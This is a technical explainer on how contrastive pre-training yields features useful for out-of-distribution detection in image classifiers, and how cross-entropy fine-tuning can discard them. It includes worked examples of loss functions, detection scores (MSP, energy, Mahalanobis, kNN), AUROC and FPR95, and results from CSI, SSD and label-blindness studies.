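# How Supervised Fine-Tuning Can Erase the Contrastive Features That Detect Anomalies, and How to Keep Them

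## Contrastive pre-training, fine-tuning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input is unlike the data a model was trained on, so that the system can withhold an answer it has no grounds to give. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, can only label an image as an aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. If it is shown a bicycle, it will still choose one of these labels, perhaps car or horse, and may give that label a high probability. A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to accept the label or reject the input.

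Many classifiers of this kind are trained in two rounds. In contrastive pre-training, which needs no labels, the network is trained to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and dissimilar outputs for different images. It is then fine-tuned on labelled examples. Cho, Seol and Lee (2021) reported in *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* that contrastive pre-training produces representations that help to detect anomalies, and that fine-tuning loses them. Judging that claim requires knowing which part of the network each round changes and which part a detector uses.

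### What counts as unfamiliar

In-distribution (ID) data is the kind of data the model was trained to classify, here photographs of the ten classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from another source or another class. Papers also call such inputs anomalies, novelties or outliers, and Cho and colleagues treat all of these as names for one problem. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues distinguish between them in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They reserve "anomaly detection" for cases where the training data may contain abnormal examples and "novelty detection" for cases with a single normal class, though they concede that researchers use the names interchangeably. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that an anomaly can also be a rare but genuine member of the training distribution,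 such as a hairless dog in the dog class.

An input can differ from the training data in its class or in its appearance. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) calls the difference semantic shift when the input's class is absent from the training labels, like the bicycle, and non-semantic shift when the class is known but its form is new, like a cartoon or sketch of a dog. Many papers call non-semantic shift "covariate shift". *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applies the same division to text, where non-semantic shift can mean known categories in documents from a different corpus.

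Whether a detector should reject the cartoon dog depends on what the detector is for, and the literature has no single answer. Hsu and colleagues wanted a score that could also reject such an input when the prediction is weak. *COOkeD* (2025) counts the cartoon dog as ID because a dog classifier should be able to label it. The "full-spectrum" tests of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, likewise include images with non-semantic shift among the inputs a detector should accept. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most work targets semantic shift. A detector that rejects every cartoon can therefore score very well or very badly, depending on which convention the test uses.

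Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred other classes) and TinyImageNet. Far-OOD sets include MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes). The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) used this grouping, and the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still gives it as standard. However, papers differ on where to draw the line between near and far. In *OpenOOD*, near-OOD data has only semantic shift, while far-OOD data also has an obvious change of style or domain. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), near and far describe how similar in meaning the new classes are to the old ones, and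 a separate scale measures changes in appearance.

### The network and its two rounds of training

The encoder, a deep network $f$, maps an image $x$ to a vector $h = f(x)$, called the features of the image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, where $h$ has 512 numbers.

During contrastive pre-training, a small network called the projection head $g$ turns the features $h$ into a shorter vector $z = g(h)$, and the contrastive loss acts on $z$. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced this arrangement in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* as part of SimCLR, the method that most later work starts from. They found that a nonlinear head between the features and the loss improves the features substantially. After pre-training, they discarded the head and kept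 the encoder.

A classification layer takes the head's place. It holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$, and computes one number per class, the logit:

$$a_c(x) = w_c^\top h + b_c.$$

In full fine-tuning, the error signal from the labels passes through the classification layer into the encoder and changes every weight. The alternative is to freeze the encoder and train only $w_c$ and $b_c$. Researchers call this linear evaluation or a linear probe, and it remains a standard test of contrastive features, as in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025). The choice matters for detection because a frozen encoder gives every input, familiar or not, the same features it had after pre-training. Full fine-tuning can change the features even of inputs that no one labelled, because they pass through the same altered weights.

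### The contrastive loss

SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and alters each one twice at random, by cropping, flipping, changing the colours or removing them. That gives $2N$ views. For a query view $i$ whose partner from the same image is $j$, the loss is

$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number chosen in advance. SimCLR uses each view in the batch once as the query and averages the losses. Cho and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images, so the denominator for each query has one term for its partner and 2,046 for views of other images.

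For example, suppose the query is a view of a dog, and its similarity is 0.9 to its own second view, 0.1 to a view of a ship and 0.5 to a view of a different dog. To keep the sum short, this example uses one view of each other image, though a real batch would hold two. Dividing the similarities by the temperature, $\tau = 0.2$, gives 4.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Their exponentials are about 90.0, 1.65 and 12.2, which add up to about 103.8. The second view's share is 90.0/103.8, or 0.867, so the loss is $-\log 0.867$, about 0.143.

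The loss falls when the partner's share rises, either because the two views of the dog move closer together or because the other images move away. The low temperature exaggerates differences in similarity. At $\tau = 1$, the same three similarities would give the partner a share of only 0.47. The low temperature also concentrates the repulsion on images that are already close. In the example, a small change in the similarity to the other dog affects the loss about 7.4 times as much as the same change in the similarity to the ship. The formula uses no labels, so the second dog gets the stronger push because it looks like the first, even though both are dogs.

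### The cross-entropy loss

Fine-tuning normally uses the cross-entropy loss. For an image $x$ with label $y$ it is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y) = -\log \frac{\exp(w_y^\top h + b_y)}{\sum_{c} \exp(w_c^\top h + b_c)}.$$

Like the contrastive loss, cross-entropy takes one exponential's share of a sum of exponentials (the "softmax"), then the negative logarithm of that share. The contrastive loss compares an image with other images and has one term in the denominator for each view in the batch, whereas cross-entropy compares the image with class weight vectors and has one term for each class. The correct class's weight vector takes the place of the partner view. If a three-class network produces logits of 4, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.72 and 1, the share is 0.936 and the loss is 0.066. Two dog images with the same logits incur the same loss, however different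 they look.

### Four OOD scores

A detector accepts an input $x$ as ID if its score $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$ and rejects it otherwise, so a high score means the input is familiar. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ from ID data alone, typically so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. *OpenOOD v1.5* acknowledges a related flaw in the benchmark's earlier version, where some OOD training data shared classes with the OOD test data. This overlap turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

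The oldest of the four scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{\exp(a_c(x))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(a_{c'}(x))}.$$

The maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its own answer. This number is misleading if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The number works as a score only because familiar inputs tend to receive even higher confidence. Hsu and colleagues explained the overconfidence by pointing out that a softmax probability is conditional on the input being in-distribution (ID). Suppose an odd image has a 0.1 chance of being ID and a 0.09 chance of being both ID and a car. The conditional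 probability of "car" is then 0.09/0.1, or 0.9, and the classifier outputs this figure without the 0.1 that would show the image is unlikely to be ID.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept the logits but dropped the division. Their energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator, and the score is its negative:

$$S_{\mathrm{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_c \exp(a_c(x)).$$

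The general formula has a temperature, set to 1 here. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy also depends on their size. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 and logits of 9, 6 and 5 both give a maximum probability of 0.936, but their negative energies are 4.07 and 9.07. Liu and colleagues showed a similar case with real images, in which one network gave a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. They argue that cross-entropy training tends to lower the energy of ID data, which would explain why the size of the logits carries information.

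Both of these scores read the logits, so neither exists until someone has trained a classification layer. The Mahalanobis score goes one step back, to the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how far the features of training examples spread around their class means in each direction. The score is

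$$S_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x) = \max_c\; -(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c),$$

the negative squared distance to the nearest class centre, in units of the data's own spread. Say the features of dogs have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input two units from the centre along the wide direction has a squared distance of 1. Two units along the narrow direction, it has a squared distance of 16, and is far more suspicious. Lee and colleagues preferred features to logits because an input can lie far from all the training data and still sit deep on one side of a decision boundary, where the softmax is confident. The score does need labels, to compute the means, but no classification layer. Cho and colleagues use a variant with a separate covariance matrix for each class.

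The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud, and Sun and colleagues found that the features they tested failed a statistical test of that assumption. Their alternative is to look up neighbours. They scale every feature vector to length 1, store those of the whole training set, and measure the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest stored vector $h_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\mathrm{kNN}}(x) = -\left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} - \frac{h_{(k)}}{\lVert h_{(k)} \rVert} \right\rVert .$$

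For CIFAR-10 they used $k = 50$ with 50,000 training images. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}$, so ranking neighbours by distance is the same as ranking them by cosine similarity. The contrastive loss uses the same similarity but applies it to $z$ rather than $h$. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) still uses this method. It sets the threshold by sorting the reference examples' own distances to their $k$-th neighbours and cutting at the chosen error rate. With 10,000 reference examples and a 5% error rate, the threshold is the 9,500th distance.

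The neighbour score needs neither labels nor a classification layer, so it can be used on a network straight after contrastive pre-training. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) introduced a related label-free score, which multiplies the length of the projection head's output $z$ by its cosine similarity to the nearest training example. Full fine-tuning can change all four scores, whereas training a linear layer on frozen features cannot change a Mahalanobis or neighbour score computed from $h$.

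### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input, and computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Suppose a detector gives five ID inputs the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four OOD inputs the scores 0.65, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The ID inputs at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each outscore all four OOD inputs, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.3 outscores two. The ID input scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 85%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%.

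FPR95 uses a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 0.3. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.65 and 0.4, and FPR95 is 50%. If the lowest ID score were 0.05 instead of 0.3, AUROC would fall moderately, to 75%, but FPR95 would jump to 100%, because the threshold would have to be below every OOD score. Having only five ID inputs exaggerates the effect, but FPR95 really is sensitive to the least typical ID inputs.

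The two measures can therefore disagree about the same network. Sun and colleagues applied all four scores to one cross-entropy classifier of CIFAR-10, with no contrastive training, and averaged over five OOD datasets:

| Score | FPR95 (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.67% | 90.86% |
| Energy | 38.02% | 93.05% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.94% | 86.50% |
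| Distance to the $k$-th neighbour | 29.15% | 94.55% |

Energy and Mahalanobis distance tie on FPR95 but differ by more than six points on AUROC. A detector's average also depends heavily on which datasets are included. The Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 9% of the SVHN house numbers and 84% of the Places365 scenes, although *OpenOOD* classifies both datasets as far-OOD.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is less suitable when one group greatly outnumbers the other. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% rejects about 500 familiar inputs at that threshold to catch five unfamiliar ones.

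## What contrastive features give a detector, and why labels are still needed

### Agreement and spread

Writing out the logarithm in the contrastive loss splits it into two terms:

$$\ell(i,j) = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}{\tau} + \log \sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)}{\tau}\right).$$

The first term rewards agreement between the two views, and the second rewards distance from the other images. In the dog example, the terms are −4.5 and 4.643, which add up to a loss of 0.143. Cosine similarity ignores length, so every output can be treated as a point on a sphere. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) describes the loss as a combination of alignment, which brings views of one image together, and uniformity, which spreads the images evenly over the sphere.

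Agreement between views would be useless to a detector on its own, because an encoder that sent every image to the same point would achieve it perfectly. In a batch of 1,024 images, that encoder would give the partner view a share of 1/2,047, for a loss of 7.62. If the two views of each image still coincide but different images lie at right angles, as evenly spread vectors in many dimensions roughly do, the loss at $\tau = 0.2$ drops to 2.69. Agreement is perfect in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from telling images apart.

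This pressure preserves detail that isn't needed to predict the class label. Under cross-entropy, a photograph of a black dog on grass and one of a spotted dog on a sofa can have the same features, because both are labelled "dog". The contrastive loss penalises identical features, so the network has to keep something that distinguishes the two, such as the coat, the pose or the sofa. An unfamiliar object may differ from the training images in this kind of detail.

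However, the agreement term also teaches the network to ignore whatever the random alterations change. Tack and colleagues measured this effect by training on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treating the other nine as OOD. Plain SimCLR reached an average AUROC of 87.9%. When they added rotation to the alterations, so that a rotated image had to match the upright one, AUROC fell to 76.5%. Too little alteration also hurts. Removing cropping lowered AUROC from 87.9% to 55.7%, perhaps because the network could then match views by superficial cues.

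### Detectors that never see a label

CSI, Tack and colleagues' method, uses rotation in the opposite way. Each image enters the batch in four orientations, and the loss treats these as four different images, so it pushes the features of an upright dog away from those of an upside-down one. An extra linear layer learns to predict the rotation, which needs no manual labelling because the training program sets each angle. At test time, the detector computes the similarity-times-length score in each orientation, adds the rotation layer's output for the correct angle, and averages over random crops. In the one-class test, rotated negatives alone raised AUROC from 87.9% to 91.6%, and the full method reached 94.3%.

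It is surprising that the length of $z$ appears in that score, since cosine similarity divides it out. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening vectors is an easy way for the network to make two views agree. Two vectors a distance of 1 apart have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if both have length 1, and 0.98 if both have length 5. The network learns to lengthen its outputs for the images it trains on, and its outputs for unfamiliar images tend to be shorter.

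Rotation doesn't suit every dataset. Tack and colleagues chose it because a plain SimCLR detector was better at detecting rotation in photographs than blur or noise. On a texture dataset, where images look much the same in any orientation, rotated negatives made detection worse, while Gaussian noise helped. CSI therefore replaces class labels with a person's judgement about which changes should count as unfamiliar.

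CSI, trained without labels on all ten CIFAR-10 classes using ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network), reached 99.8% against SVHN and 89.2% against CIFAR-100. A cross-entropy classifier on the same network, scored by maximum softmax probability, reached 88.6% and 85.8%. The two detectors differ in both training and score, so the gap can't be credited to the absence of labels. The SVHN figure is also somewhat suspect, because Tack and colleagues reached 85.9% on SVHN with a score that only measures how smooth an image's pixels are and uses no neural network. On CIFAR-100, that score reached 52.1%, barely better than chance.

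In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) report the clearest figure for plain SimCLR features, with neither rotated negatives nor fine-tuning. They trained a ResNet-50 network on unlabelled CIFAR-10, scaled the features $h$ to length 1, and computed one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole training set. The Mahalanobis distance to that mean separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 90.6%. A cross-entropy network with the same training budget and the same kind of score also reached 90.6%. With ResNet-18, the label-free detector reached 89.5%.

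The rescaling in the Mahalanobis distance was essential. Sehwag and colleagues measured AUROC along each principal direction of the features and found that the directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most were the least useful for detecting CIFAR-100 images. Euclidean distance gives those directions the most weight. They are probably less useful because the largest variations, perhaps in background or lighting, are common to photographs in general, so a new class varies along them too.

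When the datasets were swapped, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the same method's AUROC fell sharply to 69.6%. Sehwag and colleagues then gave the detector five example images from each OOD class, without retraining the network, and AUROC rose to 78.3%. With 1,000 OOD examples it rose to 89.4%. The frozen features therefore contained much of the difference between the datasets, but the label-free detector had no information about which differences to use.

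### Far-OOD, near-OOD and the choice of score

In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) investigated when label-free training is enough. They trained separate ResNet-50 networks with cross-entropy, SupCon (a contrastive loss that treats all images of one class as matching) and MoCo. Like SimCLR, MoCo learns to tell individual images apart, but it compares each query with a queue of 4,096 stored outputs from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. They did not fine-tune the MoCo network.

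The ID datasets were three greyscale sets (MNIST, the clothing of FashionMNIST and the Japanese characters of KMNIST) and two colour sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Each was tested against others, with SVHN as an additional OOD set. To grade difficulty, Keshtmand and colleagues used three classifiers to estimate how easily OOD images are mistaken for each ID class, expressed as a log-probability where values closer to zero mean easier confusion. They chose a cut-off of −6.5 by hand to separate near-OOD from far-OOD pairs. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 ranged from −4.80 to −3.53 across classes and counted as near-OOD. CIFAR-10 against SVHN was labelled far-OOD, which is only partly justified because its range of −7.25 to −6.27 extends to both sides of the cut-off.

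They scored every network in two ways. One was the Mahalanobis distance with a separate mean and covariance for each class, which needs labels even when the network was trained without them. The other was kernel density estimation, which needs no labels. It places a small bump on each training vector and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new input.

With the Mahalanobis score, MoCo was competitive on several far-OOD pairs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN it reached 90.8%, between cross-entropy at 89.1% and SupCon at 95.0%. With FashionMNIST as the ID data and MNIST as the OOD data, it had the best result, 98.0% compared with 92.1% for cross-entropy. But on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it reached only 78.4%, nine points below cross-entropy. Keshtmand and colleagues concluded that label-free features without fine-tuning work well for far-OOD detection but are ineffective for near-OOD detection.

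MNIST is an exception in their own results. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the MoCo detector had an AUROC of only 39.8% against MNIST, although few OOD sets differ more from photographs. This means it usually scored the handwritten digits as more in-distribution than real CIFAR-100 test images. On SVHN, MoCo beat cross-entropy on AUROC but had a worse FPR95, 40.8% against 28.3%.

The results also depend heavily on the score. The following figures, all for ResNet-50, cover the two CIFAR datasets in both directions:

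| Study and training | Score | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues, SimCLR | Mahalanobis, one cloud | 90.6% | 69.6% |
| Sehwag and colleagues, cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 90.6% | 55.3% |
| Keshtmand and colleagues, MoCo | Mahalanobis, one cloud per class | 78.4% | 61.4% |
| Keshtmand and colleagues, MoCo | Kernel density | 57.6% | 56.9% |
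| Keshtmand and colleagues, cross-entropy | Mahalanobis, one cloud per class | 87.5% | 73.1% |
| Keshtmand and colleagues, cross-entropy | Kernel density | 88.3% | 72.6% |

Without labels in the score, MoCo is close to chance in both directions, and it also loses its far-OOD success, dropping to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Yet the SimCLR detector in the first row uses no labels and reaches 90.6%. Differences in training and feature choice could explain much of this gap. Sehwag and colleagues trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) at a temperature of 0.5 and used the features before the projection head. Keshtmand and colleagues trained for 300 epochs at 0.07 and used the output to which the loss is applied. Temperature alone can have a large effect. When Sehwag and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.1 and then 0.01 on ResNet-18, AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 89.5% to 85.5%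 and then 71.6%. Label-free features can therefore work on near-OOD inputs, though they were weak in both studies when CIFAR-100 was the ID data.

To explain their results, Keshtmand and colleagues measured, in effect, how many directions the features use. They computed the singular values of the training features, which measure the spread along each direction, and scaled them to sum to 1. They then calculated the spectral decay $\rho$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the scaled values. $\rho$ is 0 when all directions have equal spread, and about 2.1 for four directions with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. MoCo had the lowest $\rho$ on every dataset, so its features varied in the most directions. SupCon had a lower $\rho$ than cross-entropy on every dataset except CIFAR-100.

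They suggest that this richness can help or hurt detection. An OOD image is likely to resemble some training image along some of the many directions, and it then passes as in-distribution under a kernel density score. With class labels, a score can give more weight to the directions that distinguish the classes. This agrees with what Sehwag and colleagues found about high-variance directions, but the evidence is a correlation across five training sets, and the networks differ in more than $\rho$.

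Results on larger images are just as mixed. In *CADet*, Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their score takes 50 random crops of the test image and combines two averages: how similar the crops are to each other, and how similar they are to crops of 300 held-out ImageNet images. On ImageNet-O, a set designed to be hard for ImageNet detectors, the label-free network reached 82.3%, while a supervised network with the same score reached 70.7%. On a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist, the supervised network did better, with 95.3% against 83.4%. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that backgrounds explain the reversal. A contrastive network relies on backgrounds to tell images apart, so if those behind the unfamiliar plants resemble ImageNet's, the network has more trouble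 telling that the plants are unfamiliar.

Sehwag and colleagues had found the opposite on ImageNet-O. Their label-free detector scored 45.2%, worse than chance, while the supervised network scored 75.5%. With one example image from each ImageNet-O class, the label-free detector reached 89.4%, so the features again contained useful information that the original score had not used. All these results are from 2020 to 2022 and come from networks trained from scratch on the ID images alone, unlike the large frozen models of 2026.

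### Overlapping classes

*Is it all a cluster game?* (Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues, 2022) measured how well classes separate in feature space. For each class, it compared the distances between the class's own images with the distances to the nearest other class, and divided the difference by the larger of the two. If images of one class are typically 0.4 apart and the nearest other class is 0.5 away, the separation is 0.2. A negative value means the other class is closer than the class's own members. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, separation grew steadily during training with cross-entropy and SupCon. With SimCLR it improved a little at first and then stalled, leaving classes that overlapped. Cats and dogs were hard to separate under all three losses, while frogs, cars and trucks were easier.

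This explains why a single cluster suits SimCLR. If the classes overlap, drawing a separate boundary around each gains nothing, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues confirmed that SimCLR with one cluster and the Mahalanobis distance did best on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. When the datasets were swapped, a network trained with cross-entropy and scored by cosine similarity to the class centres did best. They suggest that a hundred classes form smaller clusters packed more closely together, which makes a similar OOD dataset harder to distinguish. On the smaller ResNet-18, AUROC was lower overall, but SimCLR outperformed the supervised networks. They concluded that no method is consistently best.

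With the datasets swapped, so that CIFAR-100 is the ID data and CIFAR-10 is the OOD data, whether label-free features do better than supervised ones depends on the score. Sehwag and colleagues report 69.6% for label-free features and 55.3% for supervised ones when both use the Mahalanobis distance. But they also report 78.0% for the maximum softmax probability of a supervised classifier, a score that a label-free network cannot produce. Comparing only the Mahalanobis results would therefore understate how much labels help on this pair.

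The overlap follows from the loss. To tell the spotted dog on the sofa from the black dog on the grass, the network can use the dog or the sofa, and either lowers the loss equally, even though species matters to the later task and furniture doesn't. A cat on the same sofa may then land closer to the spotted dog than the black dog does. Keshtmand and colleagues found a related sign of this on CIFAR-10 when they measured how far the distribution of each class departs from that of the whole dataset. The total across classes was 44 for MoCo and 194 for SupCon, so the classes looked much more like the whole dataset in the MoCo features.

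A detector has trouble in the same places. When Tack and colleagues trained CSI on cats alone, its AUROC was 67.0% against dogs but averaged 86.4% against all nine other classes. When they trained it on trucks, its AUROC against cars was only 72.3%. It did much better in the reverse tests, reaching 90.3% against cats when trained on dogs and 95.0% against trucks when trained on cars. Closeness in meaning therefore doesn't fully explain which classes are hard to separate.

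Fine-tuning is hard to avoid mainly because the system has to classify as well as detect anomalies. A linear layer on frozen features can only compute weighted sums of them. If cats and dogs are mixed together in those features, no choice of weights will separate them, and the encoder itself has to change. Tack and colleagues measured 90.48% accuracy for a linear layer on frozen SimCLR features of CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18. The same architecture trained from scratch with cross-entropy reached 93.0%, about a quarter fewer errors.

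The second network's 93.0% gives only a rough idea of the accuracy to expect from full fine-tuning, which can also change every weight but starts from the contrastive features. The comparison does show that freezing the features lowers accuracy even on an easy dataset. CSI's features detect OOD images better than plain SimCLR's but don't close the gap, since their linear accuracy was 90.19%, slightly lower than SimCLR's.

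### When label-free detection must fail

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) formalizes the difficulty of knowing which differences matter. It proves that under certain conditions, which it calls label blindness, a detector trained without labels cannot work, whatever score it uses.

For example, suppose a network learns to report the number on cards whose number and colour are independent. If it keeps only the information this task needs, its features hold the number and nothing about colour. Training only on red cards doesn't change this, because the distribution of numbers stays the same. A detector that uses these features to reject blue cards has an AUROC of 50%, because a blue seven and a red seven have the same features.

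In the general statement, an input $x$ consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The training task depends only on $x_1$, and the labels that define ID and OOD depend only on $x_2$. The features $z$ minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y_1),$$

where $y_1$ is the answer to the training task, $I$ is mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another), and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between keeping little information and solving the task. If $z$ still holds everything needed for $y_1$, then the minimum requires $I(x_2; z) = 0$. Anything about $x_2$ would add to the first term without improving the second. Yang and colleagues then show that choosing the training data by a label on $x_2$ reveals nothing about $x_1$, so the result also holds for a network trained only on the ID classes.

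Exact independence is rare, so they extend the argument with Fano's inequality, which bounds the probability $P(e)$ of predicting a label wrongly:

$$H_b(e) + P(e)\log(|\mathcal{Y}| - 1) \geq H(y) - I.$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, $H_b(e)$ the uncertainty about whether an error occurs, $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the number of labels, and $I$ the information available about the label. With ten equally common classes and no information, the error rate is at least 90%, the same as random guessing. One bit of information lowers that minimum to about 42%. The inequality applies to classification rather than anomaly detection, so it is only an indirect guide to detection, but it shows that a predictor with little information about the label is still unreliable.

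The theorem rests on two strong assumptions, independence and maximal compression. Independence fails for objects in ordinary photographs, since a linear layer could not reach 90.48% on frozen SimCLR features if those features held no information about the CIFAR-10 classes. Independence is more plausible when labels concern a small or variable part of the image. Yang and colleagues give the example of facial expressions, where heatmaps of a SimCLR network showed little response around the eyebrows and mouth. Colour is another likely case, because SimCLR randomly alters it during training and ignoring it lowers the loss.

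Maximal compression is harder to check. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that deep networks discard information irrelevant to their training task. But a contrastive network needs a lot of information to tell every image apart, and the many directions that Keshtmand and colleagues found in MoCo features suggest that such networks keep far more than any one set of labels requires. Yang and colleagues also cite a general result that every compressed representation lacks the information needed to predict some label. This result rules out a universal label-free detector, although the missed label may be one that nobody cares about.

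Yang and colleagues point out that label-free detectors can score highly despite the theorem because benchmarks usually take ID and OOD images from different datasets. A detector can then succeed using features unrelated to the labels. Their alternative, Adjacent OOD detection, randomly divides the classes of one dataset into ID and OOD, so both groups share the same cameras, settings and backgrounds. They report that existing label-free methods fail this test where the theory predicts they will. Zero-shot detectors, which use a broadly pre-trained model without training on the ID data, reportedly fail in a similar way.

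Tack and colleagues' one-class experiments were already partly a test of this kind, since the nine OOD classes came from the same dataset as the ID class. CSI averaged 94.3%, which is strong evidence that the features a contrastive loss learns are related to CIFAR-10 classes. But this average can hide low scores on the pairs that matter. The detector trained on cats scored only 67.0% against dogs. A practical test should therefore hold out classes from the user's own data and report the hardest pairs separately.

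*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du et al., 2024) examines how much labels help when detection already works reasonably well. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper supports the importance of labels but does not guarantee that detection will fail without them.

The proof of label blindness also holds when the training task uses labels. If $y_1$ is the class label, the smallest sufficient features keep the class and drop everything independent of it. A detector that uses these features can miss an unfamiliar input that differs only in details independent of the class, the kind of detail that contrastive pre-training had kept.

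## How cross-entropy fine-tuning removes what detectors use

The theory of label blindness describes where an ideal training run ends, but not how ordinary fine-tuning approaches that point or how close it gets. Cho and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss because it uses only class labels, not what is unique to each image or how similar images are to one another. The gradient of the loss makes their explanation precise.

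### What the gradient can change

Let $p_c$ be the softmax probability of class $c$, and let $t_c$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy loss equals the logarithm of the softmax denominator minus the correct logit, so its derivative with respect to the logit $a_c$ is $p_c - t_c$. Each logit is $w_c^\top h + b_c$, and its derivative with respect to the features $h$ is $w_c$. The chain rule then gives

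$$\nabla_h\, \ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_{c} (p_c - t_c)\, w_c .$$

If the logits are 4, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the coefficients are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. A training step goes against the gradient, so it pushes the features towards the first class's weight vector and away from the other two. Two images with the same label and logits get the same push, so the background of the photograph matters only if it changes the probabilities.

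The coefficients always sum to zero, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so do the $t_c$. This allows one weight vector to be subtracted from all the others:

$$\nabla_h\, \ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_{c \neq 1} (p_c - t_c)(w_c - w_1).$$

For $C$ classes, only $C-1$ vectors remain, so the gradient lies in a space of at most $C-1$ dimensions. Cho and colleagues used a ResNet-34, whose features have 512 dimensions. With ten classes, the gradient spans at most nine dimensions, which leaves at least 503 directions in which the loss does not directly push $h$. Moving $h$ along any of them leaves every class probability unchanged.

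This also limits the scores that detectors compute from logits. The maximum softmax probability depends on the same nine directions. The energy score depends on at most ten, since it also changes when all the logits rise by the same amount. A Mahalanobis or neighbour score uses all 512 directions.

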